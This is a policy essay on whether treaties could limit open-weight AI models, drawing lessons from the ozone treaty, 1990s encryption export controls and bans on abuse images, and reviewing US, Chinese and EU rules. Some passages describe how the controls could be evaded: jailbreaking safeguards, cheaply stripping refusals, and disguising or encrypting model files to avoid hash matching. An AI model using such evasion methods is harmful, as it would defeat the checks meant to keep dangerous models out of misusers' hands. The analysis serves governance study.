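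DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986, and it had commercial reasons to do so. It had spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, then stopped because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained available. CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them, so a ban would create a market that did not otherwise exist. Users could tolerate higher prices because the chemical was a small part of what they paid for. If refrigerant makes up 1% of the cost of a refrigerator, a substitute at five times the price adds only 4% to the total.

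Jehn (2026) rightly stresses that the large producers changed their minds about limits only once they had found substitutes. But in 1986 DuPont still expected to need about five years to bring the main substitutes to market in volume. The producers needed the prospect of substitutes before they would accept limits, and the limits then made it worth building factories to produce them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, along with alternative technologies and financial help. But Maxwell and Briscoe point out that scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole when states signed. Research flights over Antarctica firmly linked it to chlorine only afterwards. An AI treaty might not have to wait for experts to agree either, though the public could see alarming images of the ozone hole, and AI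 risk mostly lacks an equivalent.

### What a small leak does

Every treaty has some leakage, and the ozone treaty could succeed despite a good deal of it. The world consumed about 1.17 million tonnes of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) in 1986. Ozone loss rises with total emissions, and a tonne does the same damage wherever someone releases it. If 2% of the 1986 amount, roughly 23,000 tonnes a year, had escaped the controls, the annual damage would have been about 2% of what it was before. Detection could also be slow, because a leak of that size lasting five years would do a tenth of the damage of one uncontrolled year. The treaty could succeed even with setbacks such as the illegal use of CFC-11 that Climate Home News reports at eight Chinese companies.

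Now suppose an AI treaty prevents the publication of 49 out of 50 dangerous models, so the leak is again 2%. Anyone who would have misused one of the 49 can download the fiftieth instead, and if it is about as capable, the treaty has prevented very little misuse.

The damage is limited by how many people want to misuse the model and have the chips to run it. When harm requires running thousands of copies at once, it is also roughly proportional to computing power, so someone with 2% of the chips can do about 2% of the work. The example is worst for harms that take only one success, such as the design of a pathogen. A treaty would also have achieved something if it had delayed the fiftieth model by a year.

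### Old refrigerators and old models

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for international control of advanced AI, cites the switch away from CFCs as a precedent. The comparison is a good one for the making of new models, because few companies train frontier models. A treaty could limit what those companies train or publish and leave owners of existing copies alone, as the Protocol did with refrigerator owners. The power to tighten limits within six months would also be useful as algorithmic efficiency improves.

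The comparison is much weaker for what is already in circulation, because refrigerant runs out. The UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) *Table 2 Production and Atmospheric Release*, which uses figures from reporting companies, shows that the stock of CFC-12 not yet released fell 40%, from 248,600 tonnes in 1998 to 148,500 in 2000.

CFC-11 lasts longer. The companion *Table 1 Production and Atmospheric Release* shows that in 2000 the reporting companies made 9,900 tonnes of it, 44,800 tonnes escaped into the air, and 912,600 tonnes had yet to escape. Releases were more than four times new production, so most of the damage came from old stock. Old stock is still a problem, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund is helping 127 countries list their used or unwanted chemicals and plan their disposal. But each tonne can escape only once, so a treaty that stops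 production eventually stops the harm.

Model weights don't run out, and their holders can distil them into new models, whereas the owner of a refrigerator can't use it to make more refrigerant. Chips are more like old refrigerators because they wear out and become obsolete. Gomes's plan to govern new chips and let the ungoverned share shrink therefore applies the Montreal Protocol's approach where the comparison is strongest.

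### Whether a safer model could be the substitute

Customers bought CFCs for cooling and cleaning, and neither use depended on the damage to ozone, so chemists could look for substitutes that did the same job without the harm. In AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same, as Moonshot found when it tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

The closest substitute for a powerful open model is a closed one of similar ability, which its developer can still monitor. Many businesses would hardly notice the difference, but a closed model would not satisfy users who need to work offline, keep their data in-house, alter the model or avoid depending on a foreign company. Some uses of ozone-depleting chemicals also lack a good substitute. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because nobody has found an effective alternative, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary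 report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes. But an exemption for aircraft covers a limited quantity of gas for a known use. If a treaty allowed the publication of a dangerous model because some hospitals needed it offline, everyone else could download it too.

An open model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology is another candidate. It resembles the HCFCs, transitional chemicals that do less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs. The treaty's members later decided to phase out HCFCs as well. HFCs, the next substitutes, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 members agreed to reduce those too. Governments could correct both mistakes by cutting production, but nobody could withdraw a filtered model that turned out to be dangerous after its release.

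Some AI companies do have a motive like DuPont's, since a ban on publishing powerful weights would remove cheap competitors to closed models. Maxwell and Briscoe called the ozone alliance "the green and the greedy", and the phrase could also describe supporters of such a ban. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it might gain from keeping them closed if its rivals had to do the same. But European producers suspected that DuPont came to support controls because it had a hidden technical lead, and small producers in developing countries lost their markets. Companies and countries that rely on open models could expect similar losses.

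Subsidies might win over some countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that several proposed agreements combine safety measures with sharing the benefits of AI. One version could copy the Multilateral Fund, with rich members paying for poorer ones to use closed, monitored models on condition that the poorer members did not publish or host dangerous weights.

The Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 is $695 million, or about $230 million a year. At $4 per chip-hour, that would rent about 6,600 AI chips year-round, enough for about 100 systems of the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. That much computing power would be valuable to universities and public services in small countries, but far too little for whole economies. Raising more could be difficult, since the budget is already well below the $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion that, according to the Ozone Secretariat, experts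 had estimated the Fund would need for those three years.

Access to a model is also a less secure benefit than a converted factory. The Fund can pay for new equipment once, and the country keeps it. A subsidy for AI would have to continue every year, and the provider could cut off the service in a political dispute. Running the model on computers inside the poorer country would reduce its dependence on the provider, but it would also create more places from which someone could steal the weights.

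Even a generous subsidy would work only on people who want what the safer model offers. Nobody bought CFCs to destroy ozone, so a smuggler's customers would switch once a cheaper substitute cooled as well. A person who wants help with a weapon wants the help that the safer model is designed not to give. Subsidised access could persuade governments and businesses to accept limits on new open models and shrink the market for publishing them, but that person would keep using an old copy.

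## Encryption software and other files that states have tried to restrict

The treaties on uranium, nerve gas and CFCs all regulate physical things. The closest precedent for regulating a file is encryption software, to which Gomes compared open weights. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For decades the United States tried to keep strong encryption programs from going abroad, but it had largely given up by 2000. Nearly all states still ban images of child sexual abuse, which also copy freely, and the bans have had some success.

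### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, almost no one but soldiers, spies and diplomats had access to advanced encryption, and US law classed it as a munition. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Anyone could read their paper, but the government could still control exports of finished products. It based those controls on the length of the key, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015).

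In 1994 a company that wanted to export an encryption program with keys longer than 40 bits usually could not get a licence. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1997 a Berkeley student cracked one in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 computers. A 128-bit key, which became the standard for online commerce, would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long to crack.

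In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email, and released it for free. People posted it only on American sites, but people in other countries soon had copies. Volunteers in several countries worked on the next major version, which came out in 1992 and used a cipher designed in Switzerland.

A federal grand jury began investigating in 1993 whether the spread of PGP had broken the export rules. Nobody knew whether putting a file on the internet counted as exporting it, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without settling the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted* reported that critics considered the law unenforceable because the technology was already circulating worldwide. They also pointed out that anyone could legally send the same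 code abroad on paper.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, and a floppy disk. The department let the book go anywhere but required a licence for the disk, although it held the same source code (the human-readable text of a program) as the printed pages. PGP's supporters later took advantage of this rule by printing the program's source code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the software. A frontier model would be poorly suited to this method. Even at one printed character per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about 800 million pages.

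### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the licence rules in court. He had noticed that they covered encryption programs but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. To show that this distinction made no sense, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program built around a hash function. Its source code took up less than four printed pages. The State Department at first demanded a licence for all of it, including the academic paper explaining the idea.

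In May 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority compared source code to the equations that mathematicians write for one another, and concluded that the First Amendment protects it. A government that requires a licence before publication must therefore provide strict safeguards, which the export rules lacked. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

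The judges deliberately kept the ruling narrow. They took no position on object code, the version of a program that a computer can run directly, and they said that much software surely isn't expressive. Weights look more like object code, since hardly anyone reads billions of numbers for the ideas in them. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought even source code was mainly a tool, because most people who want an encryption program want to use it, not discuss it. The same is true of most people who download a model. The majority opinion also mentions an exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger national security. The government did not invoke it for Snuffle, but might for a model that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen.

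The ruling never became a firm precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. But another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible advice for treaty negotiators too, since a treaty cannot override the US Constitution. The judges faulted the encryption rules for lacking clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court, which suggests that the protections should include all three.

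### An exemption for whatever is already public

The government gave way in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that the terms were then easier for banks and for products with key recovery, a feature that lets the authorities obtain the key. In 1998 the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that, after a technical review, companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers outside the countries it classed as terrorist. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry regarded the final rules, issued on 14 January 2000, as a victory. Those rules also let people export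 publicly available source code.

Some forty countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement that each member carries out through its own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has a general exemption for software on ordinary retail sale, but it excludes encryption software. A separate exemption for software "in the public domain" does cover encryption. Here the phrase means any software that people may freely pass on, even if someone still owns the copyright. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) makes the same exemption part of binding EU law.

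As a result, a company may need an export licence to supply a foreign customer with one program but not with another that is already free to everyone. This is reasonable for encryption, because a licence can't do much about a program that everyone has. But if states added model weights to the list and kept the exemption, the controls would not apply to the models that are hardest to contain. Kimi K3 would probably qualify for the exemption, since its own licence lets anyone pass on copies.

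States could keep controls on model weights even after the weights are published. The EU list exempts public-domain software in nine of its ten categories but not in the nuclear category, so publishing a controlled program for a nuclear plant does not release it from control. A similar rule for weights would at least give a state legal grounds to act against people who sent copies abroad.

### Why the encryption controls failed

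Open-weight AI models can be copied freely, just as encryption software can. Once the encryption program PGP was on the internet, prosecuting its author could not have removed it from foreign computers, and prosecuting the developer of a published model would not remove the copies abroad either.

But the controls did not fail completely, and some of the evidence for this comes from Kehl and colleagues, who wrote their history to argue against new limits on encryption. For years, companies such as Microsoft and Lotus sold weakened versions of their products abroad, and the US government could break that encryption. Alan Davidson, a lawyer who opposed the controls, told Congress that criminals and terrorists could get the strongest encryption while law-abiding people lacked it in the mass-market products they used. He meant this as a complaint, but it was also a partial success for intelligence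 agencies, which benefit when millions of ordinary users have weak protection. The same result would be close to useless for AI, because a rule that kept a dangerous model from law-abiding people but not from criminals would fail to stop the people most likely to misuse it.

Independent rewriting weakened the controls at least as much as copying did. A single programmer could write PGP using ideas that were already in print. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 study that found more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries making or distributing encryption products. On average, their products were about as good as American ones, so foreigners would have had strong encryption even if no American program had leaked.

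Recreating a frontier model is expensive even for someone who knows exactly how it works, because they would have to pay for the training again. So preventing the release of a model's weights keeps most people from having that model, whereas blocking the export of PGP mainly encouraged people to write something similar. However, others can distil part of a closed model's ability into their own models if they can collect enough of its answers. Several companies can also train models nearly as good within months, so a treaty would have to bind them all, though that should still be easier than binding 500 software companies.

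The American software industry, which was losing foreign customers, pressed for looser controls. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, and 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Encryption companies had to give customers the program itself, but an AI company can sell access to a closed model worldwide without releasing the weights, so a ban on publishing weights would cost it little. Companies that rely on open models would object, but the AI industry would be divided, whereas the software industry of the 1990s was fairly united.

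Governments also came to want strong encryption because online banking and shopping depended on it. In 1997 the European Commission rejected American proposals for key recovery, partly because they threatened privacy and economic growth. Weak encryption also endangered the country that required it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many phones and websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never fully removed.

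The comparison with AI is closest for a government that distrusts foreign providers of closed models. Such a government may value open weights for the same reason a bank values strong encryption, as protection that no outsider can switch off.

### Child sexual abuse material

Images and videos of child sexual abuse are as easy to copy as PGP, yet treaties require states to outlaw them. An optional protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 2000, requires its members, now more than 170, to punish people who produce or distribute such material. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, extends this to simple possession, although members may opt out of that requirement.

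A ban on possession lets police prosecute someone who holds the material without proving where it came from, and it makes keeping a copy risky. Many countries also require hosting companies to remove it once they know about it. American companies must report it to a national clearing house, which received more than 20 million reports in 2024.

Companies find many of these files using a hash function, the kind of function that Bernstein put at the centre of Snuffle. It turns each file into a short fingerprint. A host can compare the fingerprint of every upload with a list of fingerprints of known files, so its staff need not look at the pictures again. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which record a picture's broad visual pattern and usually still match after someone has resized or compressed it.

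These measures reduce circulation without ending it. Matching misses any image that isn't yet on a list, including new ones made with open image models. Offenders also trade on hidden sites. Encryption, which the United States once tried to contain, hides some of the banned files, because services with end-to-end encryption cannot read what their users send. Nobody knows how much material escapes, because the reports count only what companies find. But anyone who wants it generally has to search beyond the large platforms and risk prison.

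A similar ban on an AI model would have much less support. Hardly anyone objects to a ban on possessing abuse images, because the public has no legitimate use for them, but a powerful open model may have thousands of law-abiding users who downloaded it when it was legal. The ban would also do less good. Deleting any copy of an abuse image spares the victim some further harm, so halving the number in circulation is worthwhile. Halving the copies of a model that can help design a pathogen achieves little if the people who would misuse it keep theirs.

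### Why altered models are harder to match

Hosts could easily block exact copies of a banned model. But changing one of K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters would give the file that contains it a new fingerprint. Fine-tuning or compressing the model also changes the fingerprint, and people routinely do both for innocent reasons.

Something like a perceptual hash could work for models, because fine-tuning usually changes the parameters so little that a program can detect the resemblance to the original. It would be easier to fool than a perceptual hash for pictures, because very different model files can produce the same behaviour, while a picture can only be changed so far before it looks different to a person.

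For example, someone could renumber K3's 896 experts and adjust the part of the model that chooses between them. The model would give the same answers, but its parameters would be in a different order. A good matching program could allow for reordering, but there are other ways to disguise a model, and distillation produces a new model that need not share any parameters with the old one. The host could instead run each suspicious model and test its abilities. For a model of K3's size, this would take a rack of expensive chips, while checking a picture takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

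The largest models are easier to police than abuse images in one way, because few websites will store and distribute such large files for free. K3's files take up 1.56 TB, while an abuse image fits in an email. Small distilled models are easier to host. If people encrypt a model of any size before uploading it, the host cannot match it to known files.

### What the law can still do after release

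Takedown requests can achieve little once a model has leaked, as Meta found with LLaMA in 2023. The company had shared the weights only with approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum about a week after Meta announced the model. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept downloading the model through file-sharing networks.

A government can do more than a company that sends takedown requests. A ban that bound hosting sites and cloud companies might work better on K3.1 Pro than it would have on PGP, which ran on a home computer. Most people would have to rent the chips to run K3.1 Pro, and a cloud company required to check its customers could refuse to serve them. This would keep many casual offenders from using the model and make it more expensive for others, but it wouldn't affect a group that already had its own chips.

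Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. A state can pressure hosts, chip owners and users, but it cannot recall the copies.

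## Whether the United States, China and the EU want to restrict open weights

Pressure on hosts and chip owners works only if governments want to apply it, and a treaty needs several willing governments. The United States and China have the leading developers, and the EU has the most detailed AI law. None of the three has a general ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, and most of their rules treat open models more leniently than closed ones.

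| Measure | What it covers | Treatment of open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | Weights of the largest closed models | Exempt | Withdrawn |
| US export directive, June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two closed models | Not covered | Reversed |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Tests of closed frontier models before release | Excluded | Voluntary |
| Chinese draft export list, October 2026 | Transfer of AI technology abroad | Exempt once public, with simpler licences for open-source exports | Proposed, with some registration already required |
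| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Fewer duties, except for the most powerful models | Binding |

### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule known as the AI Diffusion Framework. It mostly concerned chips, but it also required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department chose to exempt published weights, saying that the benefits of letting developers publish them currently outweighed the risks.

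A second exemption covered any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This made sense for an export rule, since requiring a licence achieves little when foreigners can download a better model. But each new best open model would have exempted more closed ones. With open models three to ten months behind closed ones, the government could have controlled a new closed model for only about that long.

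The rule even gave some foreign companies a reason to publish their weights, because it applied to large models they trained on American chips unless they made the weights public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, warns that countries with limited access to American chips might turn to open-source development to get around those limits.

The threshold of 10^26 operations was also very high. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens, several times what developers usually report. The rule would probably not have covered such a model even without the exemptions.

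In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The administration objected that the rule burdened companies and offended countries given second-tier status. It did not object to how the rule treated open weights. Two months later it published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI.

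### Two closed models switched off

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one living in the United States, access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the department was worried about a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking.

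The government soon reversed its decision on Fable 5, but a single letter to one company had been enough to cut off every user. The next day Z.AI released GLM-5.2, the open model that refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests, under a licence that permits almost any use. American officials had forced Fable 5 offline because its safeguards might fail, but they had no comparable power over GLM-5.2, which has hardly any safeguards.

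Graylin and Rosenwasser treat GLM-5.2 and new models from a Japanese laboratory and the city government of Rio de Janeiro as responses to the directive. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the directive can have affected only the timing and the advertising. They are more convincing when they argue that foreign customers now have a reason to doubt American suppliers.

Security experts asked the government to lift the controls because other models had comparable hacking abilities. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, their examples included a Chinese model, Kimi 2.7. If they were right, the directive deprived defenders of a tool but did little to hinder attackers.

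### The American debate over Chinese models

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The technology industry objected in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories concede that open weights carry real risks but oppose a ban, arguing that open models lower costs and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in them.

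Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. OpenAI is a partial exception because it also publishes some models. It signed the letter even though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights.

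Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter but also opposed a ban. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he argued that barring American businesses from using open models would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would have to be global, so China would need to agree. Amodei thinks it might, because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

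The testing proposal differs from the letter more than it seems to, because tests achieve little unless failure has consequences. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June Amodei endorsed giving the government power to block unsafe releases. A developer whose closed model fails could add filters or restrict who uses it, but the developer of an open model could not rely on either measure after release. Requiring the same tests for open and closed models could therefore stop companies from publishing the strongest open models, even without a rule against open weights. That would be the right result if those models were dangerous enough, but it would also help companies that sell closed ones. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, has called such scrutiny potential regulatory capture, meaning that established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

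Sacks also objects that a testing agency would put American companies at a disadvantage to China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already has constraints. Every public-facing AI service there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. This shows that a country can review models before deployment and still compete. But the Chinese reviews are best known for controlling content, and they apply to services inside China, so a service could pass even if the same model's weights helped a hacker abroad.

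After an executive order in early June, White House officials showed companies a framework for voluntary government tests of advanced models before release. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so the public account comes from people at the briefings. Those people described a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The next day, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

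The framework may exclude open models because it relies on developers' cooperation. It "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", as an industry consultant put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers have little reason to show American officials a model before release, but that doesn't explain leaving out American open models, which officials could test on the same voluntary terms as closed ones.

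### China's support for openness, and its draft controls

Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that China has gone "all in" on open-source AI. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Government support played a substantial role in this growth, but Stanford's AI institute, HAI, sees no guarantee that the support will continue.

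In a speech at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI and the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China had proposed a year earlier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that he demanded in the same speech that AI be secure and controllable. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

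On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, describes two tiers. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government functions or key information infrastructure. Other "important" large models could be exported only with permission. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps without restriction.

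In their June directive, US officials tried to stop foreigners from using models that stayed on a company's own service. The Chinese draft does not restrict such use and instead controls the transfer of the model itself, which better fits the risks of open weights.

Like the American rule of 2025, the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. Under the American rule, a developer could avoid the licence by publishing, but the Chinese draft may not allow this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it includes simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company may need permission for the first release. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out. Six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to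 release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). If first releases do require approval, the Chinese government can block a model before publication, after which no government can keep it from spreading.

The government might not use that checkpoint mainly for safety. The commerce ministry did mention AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. But the government also wants to keep core technology in the country, so officials might hold back a commercially valuable model and approve a more dangerous one.

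There is little evidence so far that Chinese companies are turning towards closed releases. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without publishing the weights, but it had kept earlier Max models closed too. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the government proposed the controls. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS calls the draft a potential shift, and the evidence supports about that much. The Jamestown Foundation, another American think tank, expects a tiered system in which companies release basic models freely, officials review frontier models, and the most sensitive ones stay in China.

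### The EU's exemption and its ceiling

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from these duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, run adversarial tests (trying to make the model misbehave) and report serious incidents. These duties are the same for developers of open and closed models. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

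Training a model with K3's active parameters on about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a leading model, would take 10^25 operations, so K3 very probably falls into this category. Even if it doesn't, its licence would probably disqualify it from the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission ruled out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission, as Moonshot's does for large companies that sell access to the model.

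The EU therefore comes closest to Amodei's proposal of equal treatment, though its rules are harder to apply after release. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes a version without safeguards would usually escape these duties.

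### The case against restriction

Countries that rely on foreign technology have good reason to want open weights, because a downloaded copy is permanent, even though that permanence is a problem for a treaty. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. A government could regard the loss of an American model as a remote possibility until June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

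Open weights do not make a country fully independent, though. Lawfare compares China's open models with the telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain bargaining power over its own network. Running open weights similarly requires chips and other technology. A country could keep running an old model if its supplier stopped publishing new ones, but it would fall further behind each year.

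Price matters more than sovereignty to many users in poorer countries, who can adapt an open model to a local language without paying to train one. A fund the size of the ozone treaty's could not replace that benefit. A treaty that took away future open models would therefore have to offer poorer countries much more, or set its threshold high enough to exempt most useful models.

The industry letter also warns against leaving the strongest AI to a few companies, where a single failure or breach could affect everyone who depends on them. A ban on publishing weights would increase that concentration and also give more power to governments with authority over those companies. Open models only partly limit this concentration of power, because they lag behind the most capable models and the largest are expensive to run. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most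 powerful model and keep it secret, and open weights elsewhere would not prevent that.

The letter's signatories expect open models to help defenders, who need tools as good as the attackers'. This is plausible for software, because a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it before anyone exploits it. The June directive also showed that defenders who rely on a closed model can lose it overnight. But Amodei doubts that the argument applies to biology. If a model helped someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, making and distributing a vaccine would still take years. This objection seems right to me, so a rule could reasonably treat biological and hacking abilities differently.

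Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models would push their use into settings that nobody supervises. If a cloud company had to refuse K3, for example, some customers would move it to private servers where no one watches for abuse. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if American developers stop publishing open models, users will turn to Chinese ones. Hedlin would rather the United States made safer American open models a national priority.

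Both objections are strongest against a restriction that applies in only one country or to a model people already have. If a treaty stopped every leading developer from publishing a new model, there would be no public copy to move and no equally capable foreign substitute. But a treaty would strengthen the objections about sovereignty and concentrated power, because a country that distrusted its supplier could no longer turn to an open model from a rival supplier.

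### Unable or unwilling

Governments cannot control copies of published weights, but they can often control whether a company in their territory publishes new ones. The US Commerce Department considered controls on published weights in 2025 and judged that openness had greater benefits. Chinese officials discussed barring release, then proposed lighter rules. Governments' unwillingness has therefore been the main obstacle to limiting future releases, at least by large companies that publish under their own names.

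However, free copying helps to explain why governments are unwilling to restrict open weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have an independent 50% chance of publishing a dangerous model next year. The chance that at least one does is about 97%. If one government stops three of them, the chance is still 75%, and only that government's companies are restricted. If other governments stop the remaining two as well, the chance falls to zero. A government therefore gains little from acting alone and much more from acting with the others.

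Sacks's objection depends partly on this problem, which is the sort a treaty can solve. He expects China not to accept the constraints that Amodei wants for American companies, so a verified agreement with China would remove that part of his case. He would still have his worry about regulatory capture, and Nvidia would still want to sell more chips. The Chinese government would also have to give up some of the foreign influence it gains from free models.

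In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. They could discuss such a bargain there, but neither government has yet offered to stop publishing open weights.

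## A draft treaty that limits training: how far concentrated computing power can be governed

Scher and colleagues have drafted a detailed treaty that the United States and China could discuss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The draft is the strongest reply to the problem of free copying because it limits training. It would not require any company to stop publishing weights.

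### What the draft would forbid

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any other training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at declared, monitored sites |
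| Research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or forbidden |

The draft treaty limits the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Its drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The ban starts slightly below the amount used to train good open models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. A model like Kimi K3, which probably took around 10^25 FLOP, would use ten times the limit.

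A new Coalition Technical Body would do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear material. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee it. The body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Training that needs approval could start only after American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, had agreed in writing. Developers would have to show them the code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. The body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars.

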